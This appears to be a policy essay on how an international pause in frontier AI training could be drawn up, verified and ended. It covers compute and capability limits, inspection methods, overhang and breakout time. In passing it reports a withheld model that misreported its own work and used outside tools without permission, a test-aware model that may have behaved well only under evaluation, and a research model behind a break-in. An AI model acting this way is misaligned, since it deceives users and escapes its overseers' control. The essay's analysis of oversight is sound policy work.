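On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone than that predecessor to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

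This was a withheld release, not a training pause. OpenAI had already trained the model, and it planned to concentrate on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable. Withholding the finished model protected customers from an unreliable product but didn't stop OpenAI from developing the next one. It may well have cost more than pausing some training for two weeks.

The distinction matters because some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A rule against releasing unsafe models would not have prevented the break-in, but a pause in the right training or testing might have.

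A withheld release is easier for outsiders to observe, since anyone can see that a model isn't on sale, but they can't see whether its developer is using it internally to build a successor. An agreement that limited only releases would therefore be fairly easy to check but would leave much of the race unrestricted, much as the 1963 treaty let nuclear tests continue underground.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

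In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions as part of its new Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under this original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

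By May 2025, Anthropic had committed to pause training under specific conditions. The commitment applied if Anthropic had a model capable enough to need the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against most attempts to steal its weights, but couldn't provide those protections. If another model in pretraining proved at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

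A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In the introduction to version 3.0, it attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the latter unilaterally.

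The new promises to delay depend on competitors, and they concern models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
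- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, when a pause would be hardest and perhaps most valuable. The second promise is at least reciprocal, like a ceasefire that one side observes as long as the other does. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence.

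Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

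These are serious reasons, and the argument about competitors is much the same as the one for an international agreement. But they would make a poor case for leaving a treaty. The Vienna Convention lets a party cite a change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties didn't foresee it. Anthropic had foreseen reckless competitors in a footnote, and wrote in the new policy that the situation had "not yet arisen".

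Leaving a voluntary policy is far simpler. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can give no advance notice. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. By comparison, Prussia and Denmark agreed to give each other a month's notice before ending their 1848 armistice.

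thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's behaviour that summer was somewhat better than they feared. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July the policy included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises didn't cover (Anthropic, version 3.4). Within weeks it did pause some training. A competitor could take some comfort from that, but could hardly plan around it.

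OpenAI's commitment is no more permanent. When it announced its pause, the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but OpenAI can change them without asking anyone who relied on them.

### Pacing, or cleaning up after an accident?

Some people in the industry took the summer's pauses as a sign that slowing down was possible. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?", a reference to the July letter from AI company employees. Roon hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything. Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating such pacing across companies and countries.

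Others saw the changes as little more than incident response. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called them a good first step but told Nolan that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Gizmodo accused both companies of paying lip service to global guardrails while continuing their own development.

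Anthropic's description of its summer measures mostly supports the sceptics. The company distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which requires coordination that others can verify. It places the summer measures in the first category.

OpenAI's largest run is the best evidence for the more hopeful reading. When the two weeks were up, the company kept that run on hold while it gathered evidence about alignment from smaller ones, which is roughly what advocates of pacing want developers to do. If it had only wanted to repair its servers, it could have restarted everything then. A competitor could not have checked the evidence or objected to the restart, but OpenAI at least showed that a company could delay a large run for a safety reason.

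## No front line: what would break a pause, and who would see it

A rival trying to check OpenAI's pause in August 2026 would not have known where to look. From outside, a data centre that has stopped training looks much like one that hasn't, especially if it still serves customers.

A ceasefire is easier to monitor when two armies face each other across a front line. Each army knows where it has to stay, anyone can see that soldiers on the wrong side are in breach, and monitors know where to put observation posts. In Korea the demarcation line held, but the ban on new weapons, which inspectors had to check crate by crate, lasted only four years.

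Negotiators of an AI pause would have to invent a line. They could draw it at an amount of training compute, at reinforcement learning, at large chip clusters, at a measured level of capability, or at research itself.

### Training compute

Most proposals start with compute. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size and carry it out under monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses compute thresholds, but only as a stand-in for a better rule. Such a rule might allow a model once other countries had accepted the case for its safety, but the science of AI safety is not yet good enough to make this easy to discuss.

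A compute limit would stop the very largest training runs but miss some smaller ones that matter. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The main AI safety laws of California and New York use that number as their threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ instead.

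"Most" is not "all", and the largest Claude models may well have used more. But any fixed number will let more through each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Suppose this compute falls by a factor of $g$ a year. After $t$ years under a fixed cap $C$, a developer can train a model that would have needed

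$$C_{\text{eff}} = C\,g^{t}$$

when the cap began. The table gives the growth factor, $g^t$.

| Time under the cap | $g=3$ | $g=6$ | $g=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Two years | 9 | 36 | 400 |

The middle column uses the estimate of about sixfold a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never run on the same tests. The last column comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This kind of progress matters most for a country that secretly tries to copy the leader. The MIRI piece forecasts about a twentyfold reduction over the next year, but its 80%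 interval runs from twofold to two-hundredfold, so the rate is very uncertain.

The movement hardly matters in a six-week pause, but the parties to a treaty would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would probably disagree about how much. After one year, a cap of $10^{26}$ should fall to about $3 \times 10^{25}$ if $g$ is 3, but to $5 \times 10^{24}$ if $g$ is 20. The companies that know the most about $g$ also have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

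A cap might reduce $g$, because some methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that barely improves efficiency at $10^{20}$ FLOP but improves it fourfold at $10^{25}$. Researchers under a low cap couldn't use such a method, and might never find out how good it was. But McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

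The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one run. A developer could stop just below the cap, save a checkpoint and later continue from it under a new name. The sensible rule is to add up all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors. Whether to include the compute that another model used to write the training data is less clear. Ordinary scientific computing complicates matters further, since a large weather simulation can use a lot of compute without producing anything like a frontier model.

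### Reinforcement learning

A pause on pretraining alone would miss much of the training that makes models more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss (0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3), but 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

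The parties could also pause reinforcement learning, as OpenAI partly did in August, but an inspector would struggle to distinguish reinforcement learning from other work. Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run are running the model, as they do when answering customers. A safety evaluation also looks much the same, except that nothing updates the model's weights afterwards, so the inspector would have to detect those updates.

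A complete ban would also stop some of the work that a pause is meant to allow, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models honest and harmless. An exemption for alignment training would be reasonable, but an inspector would then have to judge the purpose of each set of tasks, and Anthropic alone has thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

Kaplan worries about the opposite mistake, a limit on pretraining that leaves reinforcement learning free. Developers could then train smaller pretrained models much harder with reinforcement learning, or move ordinary next-token prediction into that stage under another name. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Among four recent Claude models that entered the later stages of training together, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour in automated audits (3.19) and the largest had the best (2.67). Kaplan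 calls this result preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test.

### Clusters of chips

A large cluster is the nearest thing AI has to territory. It stays in one place, draws a lot of power and needs cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. The number of chips needed to perform $C$ operations in time $t$ is

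$$N = \frac{C}{r\,t}$$

where $r$ is the useful speed of one chip. At $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a developer that wanted to complete $10^{26}$ operations within a six-week pause would need about 69,000 H100s. With roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the servers and cooling, the site would draw nearly 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

But the hardware needed would shrink here as well. At sixfold progress a year, the same capability would take about 11,500 chips and 16 megawatts after one year, and 1,900 chips and under 3 megawatts after two. Newer chips would need even less power. A 3-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

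On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP and that this year's improvements cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so matching it would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP. If this is roughly right, monitoring large clusters would work for now, though perhaps not for long.

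An observer who can see a cluster still learns little about what its chips are doing. Turning the chips off would be easy to verify but would also cut off customers. Restricting the fast connections between groups of chips would be more selective, because pretraining requires the chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas a small group can answer customers by itself. Slow connections would hinder reinforcement learning less, because the model's attempts at different tasks can run separately.

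### Measured capability

People mostly worry about what a model can do, so a limit on capability would address the danger most directly. It would apply whether the improvement came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data. But a model can be fully tested only after training, when the forbidden model already exists.

Outsiders would also find out late. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's version of the index, and an internal model from November scored 186.3. Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December, scored 179.4. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models would have been more than two months behind at that point.

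Pretraining loss gives an earlier warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on test data drawn from OpenAI's own code. The company's unreleased November model was at 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. If that rate continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, and 0.68 after four. The steep part of the trend covers less than a year, so these dates are very rough, but a limit in that range could start to matter early in 2027.

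However, a model with lower loss isn't always more capable. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower on the capability index. A limit at 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse by changing the learning rate near the end of pretraining or adding another training objective, without harming the finished model. Customers don't buy models for their loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by doing this. Kaplan argues that looking weak on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie. That seems right for public models, but a developer can make an internal model look weak without losing customers.

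Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. A combination of measures is harder to game than one number, but it gives the parties more to dispute. For example, a better prompt or new tools can raise a model's score without any training, and one side might call that a breach.

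### Research itself

If researchers keep improving their methods during a pause, $g$ keeps weakening every other limit. Kaplan thinks a developer with unrestricted research might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. This is a strong argument for limiting research too.

A ban on research could stop large experiments and make people reluctant to publish. It would miss a good idea that someone tested on a few dozen chips or just wrote down. It would also affect safety research, since finding out why a model ignores instructions helps make it both safer and more useful. Because AI models write most of the code, an inspector checking on a research team would have to look at the work of thousands of AI agents as well as the staff's.

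Companies can at least measure some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would check these figures with the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

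Outside evaluators could pass on only some of what they learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR still published its main conclusions. An evaluator could do the same for a pause, reporting whether each side had complied without revealing how either trains its models. But it would be hard to find one that Washington and Beijing both trusted enough to do this.

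### How inspectors could check

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) groups verification methods by whether they need the other side's cooperation. A government can photograph its rival's data centres without permission, but it needs the rival's consent to question the staff.

In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a detailed treatment of the methods. They divide them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and see the three as complementary. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. Nobody has yet used these methods against a government that was trying to cheat, so the lags in the table are rough judgements.

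| Method | Best at finding | Readiness | Likely detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or relocated chips | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones | Weeks to months |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Days to weeks once a site is running |
| On-site inspection | Odd activity at declared sites | Usable once the parties grant access | Hours to days with resident inspectors |
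| Workload checks | Forbidden jobs on declared chips | Mostly in development | Hours to days once installed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Usable now, if the law protects people | Weeks to years |

A *chip registry* lists each advanced chip with its owner and location, and inspectors make random visits to count the chips. Few companies make such chips, so new ones are fairly easy to record at the factory. Chips already sold are harder to record. If the registry missed one per cent of the world's stock of about 20 million H100 equivalents, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, nearly three times as many as the six-week run above would need.

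Satellites can show construction, cooling equipment and waste heat, while electricity records can show how heavily a site is being used. Neither can reliably distinguish training from other heavy use. Both are much better at finding a hidden 100-megawatt site than a 3-megawatt one.

*On-site inspectors* could work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, examine the equipment and ask people what they were doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares the difficulty of hiding a training run from them to that of taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is reasonable for sites that the inspectors know about, but a developer could hide a training run at a site they don't know about.

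*Workload checks* are more technical. In one version, the operator declares each job in advance and hands over a digital fingerprint of its code, data and successive checkpoints. Inspectors choose a short stretch of a job at random, and a computer that both sides trust reruns it and reports only whether the result matches. The inspectors then compare the declared jobs with the total work the chips could have done, because a large secret job would leave a gap. Network taps and power meters help find such gaps. Inspectors can also require the operator to fill a chip's memory with random data, which proves that nothing else remains there.

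The secrecy problem looks solvable in principle. As an article in Lawfare explains, cryptographic methods allow one party to prove that it ran certain code on certain data without revealing the data. They can't prove that the party ran nothing else on an undeclared computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, discusses this problem and the tension between giving inspectors access and protecting secrets. It describes one scheme as workable, with special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both countries have checked. Neither exists yet on the necessary scale, so a pause in the next few months would have to rely on cruder methods.

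Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that different rules need different tools. Checking that training follows the agreed code and data, for example, is a different task from checking that the model now helping researchers has passed its safety tests. Amodo is building such tools and so has an interest in the argument, but governments probably do need to choose the rule before engineers can finish the equipment.

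*Interviews and whistleblowers* may be the only way to find secret research. A large project needs many people, and any of them might talk. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its main mechanisms and warns that companies' own reports are no substitute for outside checks. Someone reporting a secret government project would be much harder to protect, because they could face prison for espionage.

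Using several methods helps less than it would if their failures were independent. A secret site with unregistered chips, for example, would escape the registry, the resident inspectors and the workload checks for the same reason. With independent failures, three methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight.

The speed of detection matters as much as the final detection rate. Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it stops complying, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. With 200,000 H100s, a developer could finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in about two weeks, so inspectors who took three weeks to notice would be too late to stop it.

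### Staging violations

The parties could replace some of these guesses with measurements by staging violations for each other's inspectors to find.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the inspectors miss a proportion $m$ of violations, and the tests are independent, they will catch all $n$ staged runs with probability $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $m$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

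$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 30 successes in 30 tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The inspectors would need 300 straight successes to lower that bound to 1%, far too many for a six-week trial.

The same rule applies to detection speed. If inspectors catch all 30 runs within five days, the parties can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of similar violations would take longer to catch.

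The test results can be pooled only if the tests are similar. Suppose the 30 tests consist of six each of five kinds, such as a mislabelled reinforcement learning run or a job spread over several sites. Even a perfect record would then leave an upper bound of 39% on the chance of missing a violation of each kind. The parties may learn more by concentrating on the two or three violations that worry them most.

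The trial should also include ordinary jobs, because an inspector who reports everything will catch every staged violation and still be useless. If a monitoring system examines 10,000 jobs a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand, the parties will have 60 false alarms to sort out in six weeks. Each one takes time and could start an argument, so the trial should measure how quickly inspectors can clear a permitted job as well as how often they catch a violation.

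The cost of staged runs is probably tolerable. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a three-day run on 10,000 chips would cost about $1.4 million. Thirty such runs would cost about $43 million, which is a small sum for the largest AI companies.

Cheating at secret sites is the hardest kind to test for. To stage a violation at one, a government would have to build a hidden data centre, then reveal it and how it was hidden. No government is likely to show a rival its best methods of concealment. A trial would therefore give fairly good estimates of how often cheating is detected at declared sites, but poor estimates for secret ones, where a determined government would be most likely to cheat.

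### Ceasefires without front lines

Many ceasefires also have no front line. Guerrillas and soldiers often live in the same districts, and ships and aircraft don't hold positions as infantry do. In these cases, the parties list the acts they will not commit. In May 2006, for instance, Nepal's government and the Maoist rebels agreed on a 25-point code of conduct that barred both sides from recruiting new fighters. They signed a peace accord six months later.

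So an AI pause could work without an equivalent of a front line if it had a good enough list of prohibited activities. The list might include new pretraining runs, any increase in the size of existing runs, and any reinforcement learning outside a set of approved environments. This is more promising than searching for one perfect measure, because each item can cover something the others miss.

Lists of forbidden acts work in war largely because most of those acts have victims. An ambush leaves dead soldiers, and their own side will complain at once. Nobody is hurt when a developer secretly starts a training run, so no injured party comes forward, and inspectors have to find the run themselves. Recruiting fighters and smuggling weapons also have no immediate victim, and they are among the hardest acts to police in a ceasefire. Almost all the rules of a pause in AI training would forbid acts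 of this kind.

The other reply is that large data centres are a kind of territory. They take a year or more to build and can't be moved quickly, and inspectors can be stationed inside them. Inspecting them is probably enough today to check a short pause in the largest pretraining runs. Six weeks of progress hardly changes how many chips a forbidden run would need, and a secret site would have to draw about as much power as a small city.

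This argument is much less convincing for a ten-year treaty. The amount of computing that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink every year, until they had to watch thousands of ordinary buildings as well as the large sites. Reinforcement learning and research would be hard to police from the start. A short pause could therefore go well partly because it covered the kind of training that is easiest to see, and its clean record would be weak evidence that inspectors could enforce the rest of a treaty.

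## Resuming after a pause

A revocable pause is appealing largely because a party can go back to training if things go badly. But "going back" could mean having the legal right to resume, having the chips and staff to do it, or being in the same position as before when training restarts. A pause that gives the parties the legal right to resume is revocable, but it is reversible only if they can also recover their old position, which Germany could not do after the armistice of November 1918.

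| Pause | Right to resume | Ability to resume | Position on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | On the agreed date | Within days, from saved checkpoints | Almost unchanged |
| One year | On the agreed date, or after notice | Weeks or months | More compute, better methods, perhaps new rivals |
| Dismantled chip clusters | Whatever the text allows | Perhaps a year or more, less if the chips are in storage | Depends on who rebuilds fastest |

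OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows how easy it is to resume after a short pause. Resuming after a year would be harder, because the chips would probably be serving customers, who would object to losing them, and some researchers would have left. Kennedy had similar trouble retaining nuclear scientists. If the parties have dismantled their clusters, the legal right to resume is of little use until they rebuild them.

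A pause does not undo the progress developers have already made. Their trained models are files they can copy, nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, and researchers will still know which methods work. A party that breaks a pause therefore starts from its own best model or, at worst, from the best model with open weights.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the computing power and methods that build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate over the pause proposed in 2023, describes the worry that a six-month pause would barely slow chip improvement, so companies would then rush to use six months of progress at once.

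Suppose that usable compute grows by a factor of $c$ a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ a year. After a pause of $T$ years, a developer could start a training run larger than its last one, in effective terms, by a factor of up to

$$J = (c\,g)^T$$

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate and efficiency improves sixfold a year, $J$ is 1.1 after a two-week pause, 1.4 after six weeks and 15 after a year. The new model would still take months to train. Without a pause, developers would have made the same gains in several steps, with a chance to test each model before building the next.

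A company could exceed this figure by renting more chips for its first run. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But there are good reasons to expect a smaller jump.

Investment might fall during a pause, which would make the jump smaller. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. A long pause would weaken the case for spending more. If companies bought only as much computing power during the pause as in the year before, $c$ would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6. Researchers would also learn less without large training runs. If that also halved $g$ to 3, the jump after a year would be about fivefold instead of fifteenfold. A six-week pause would hardly affect investment, since companies have already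 ordered the chips, but the jump after such a short pause would be small anyway.

Developers also learn how to manage large runs by gradually increasing their size. A company that went straight to a run 15 times larger might waste a lot of money, so it would probably do a few runs of intermediate size first, even if no rule required them.

History offers little support for the worry. The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for sudden catch-up growth after interruptions and found no good examples, only a partial one in land speed records. A reply on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, suggests why AI may be different. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. That seems right, especially if companies keep buying chips to serve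 customers. *Cruxes for overhang* predicts that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between resuming at its old rate and returning fully to the old trend.

A staged restart could spread any remaining jump over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that uses half of its compute for capability research and whose total compute quadruples every year. If the lab starts a year late, it needs to use only an eighth of its compute for capability research to follow its original path exactly. Regulators could hold it to that share and leave the rest for customers and safety research. If methods had also improved during the year, regulators would have to set the share lower.

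The parties would have to decide whether developers may make up the lost time. Growth of fifteenfold a year is about 25% a month. If the limit on training rises at that rate from its old level, progress stays a year behind the old trend permanently. To return to the trend within a year, the limit would have to rise by about 57% a month, which would recreate much of the rush that staging was meant to prevent.

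Restarting in stages also requires rules that stay in force after the pause ends. If the pause collapses because one side cheated, neither side is likely to accept a slow restart, so overhang is most dangerous when the trial fails.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works through an extreme case. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would hold back software progress while the stock of chips kept growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an AI-driven burst of progress about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, a burst that would have taken a year with 2030's compute could take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the burst could take a day or less.

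Forethought leans towards first stopping the construction of new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. That would bring $c$ close to 1, and governments could still add chips later, which is much easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks that raising capability through better software is probably less safe than through more compute.

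### Breakout time

A party that secretly resumes training can use its overhang before the other parties use theirs. The others have to detect the violation and respond within its breakout time, which is the time it needs to reach the capability the pause was meant to prevent.

Breakout time shrinks as training methods improve. With 20,000 H100s, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes nearly five months. If methods become six times as efficient over a year, training a model of the same capability takes about 24 days on the same chips. To keep breakout time at five months, the parties would have to cut the allowance from 20,000 chips to about 3,300.

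The same thing happens to a follower chasing a leader that has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts with a follower six months behind. The follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress from copying the leader and has less left to copy as it closes the gap. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

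Here $G$ is the capability gap, $\delta$ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and $a$ is the speed of its own research. While everyone complies with the pause, $G$ stays constant, but $a$ rises as the follower acquires chips. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a violation would therefore detect one before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later, even if everyone had complied until then.

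As the time to react shrinks, the parties need more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to at least 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, which is faster than the world's recent growth. But any growth in the follower's computing power would increase the monitoring needed.

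A short pause largely avoids the problem. If the leader is due to restart before a follower training in secret could catch up, it stays ahead even if inspectors miss the violation. A secret head start of six weeks isn't enough for a follower that needs twelve months to catch up. This reasoning doesn't apply to violations by the leader, which is already at the frontier. If a pause forbids anything better than today's best model, the leader could break it with its next modest improvement.

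### Designing for a longer breakout

A proposal from September 2026 is modeled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The parties would set the limit far enough below a dangerous capability that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to reach it. Dangerous capability here means fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack.

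The target breakout time is long to leave a safety margin. AI speeds up AI research, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model may take much less time than the fifth before it, and nobody can forecast this well. If the estimated breakout time is three years and the actual time is one, governments still have a year to respond. The parties could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or weaker models, and would tighten either limit if someone leaked a better method.

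The design is sensible, but the starting point is a serious difficulty. The proposal estimates that fully autonomous self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace. To reach the proposal's target, companies would have to delete some of their best models, including GPT-6. The proposal also estimates that the best open-weight models are only six to eight months behind the frontier, so deletion would gain at most about that much time. The rest of the delay would have to come from limits on chips and research.

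Deletion is also hard to verify, since a company could keep a copy, and its engineers would still remember how they trained the model. Chips, unlike Iran's centrifuges, earn money, so making companies give up most of them would be far more expensive. The United States and China would also have to trust an authority to order further deletions whenever methods improved, and they have never trusted any common body that much.

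### Easy to leave, hard to rely on

A pause that is easy to leave is also easier to join. A company will accept six weeks without new training runs much more readily if it can keep its chips, staff and unfinished models. But if every company keeps them, any of them could restart within days. If they all dismantle their clusters instead, a cheat would need much longer to restart, but few companies will agree to that.

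Dismantling also slows the parties that comply, because they have to rebuild before they can respond to the discovery of a secret cluster. In Gan's model, a two-month delay in restarting moves the last date on which the agreement is worth keeping from month 18.9 to month 10.9. To avoid this delay, the parties could keep some chips idle but ready, perhaps in a third country, where no party could seize them quickly.

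Plan A tries to avoid the dilemma by making new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, both countries would lose these data centres and be left with smaller stocks of chips, roughly in proportion to what they had owned before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, presents this as a return to a status quo agreed in advance.

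Destroying the data centres would restore the balance of chips but not of knowledge, because, as Forethought points out, a cheating party could first copy its new models and methods elsewhere. The injured party might also decide against the destruction. Under Plan A's figures for 2040, China would have somewhat more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction, but only a tenth as much once both had to rely on their stockpiles. If the United States cheated, carrying out the destruction would therefore wreck much of China's economy and leave China further behind.

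As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the agreement and a large part of both economies.

### The last weeks of a pause

How a pause ends affects how the parties behave before it does.

If the pause *lapses* on a fixed date, developers will gather data, line up chips and test their code in advance so that they can start their largest run as soon as it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the limits might have to cover these preparations too, which would make the limits harder to enforce. A lapse also gives all developers the same restart date, so they all use their overhang at once. Its great advantage is that training can resume without anyone having to accuse another party of anything.

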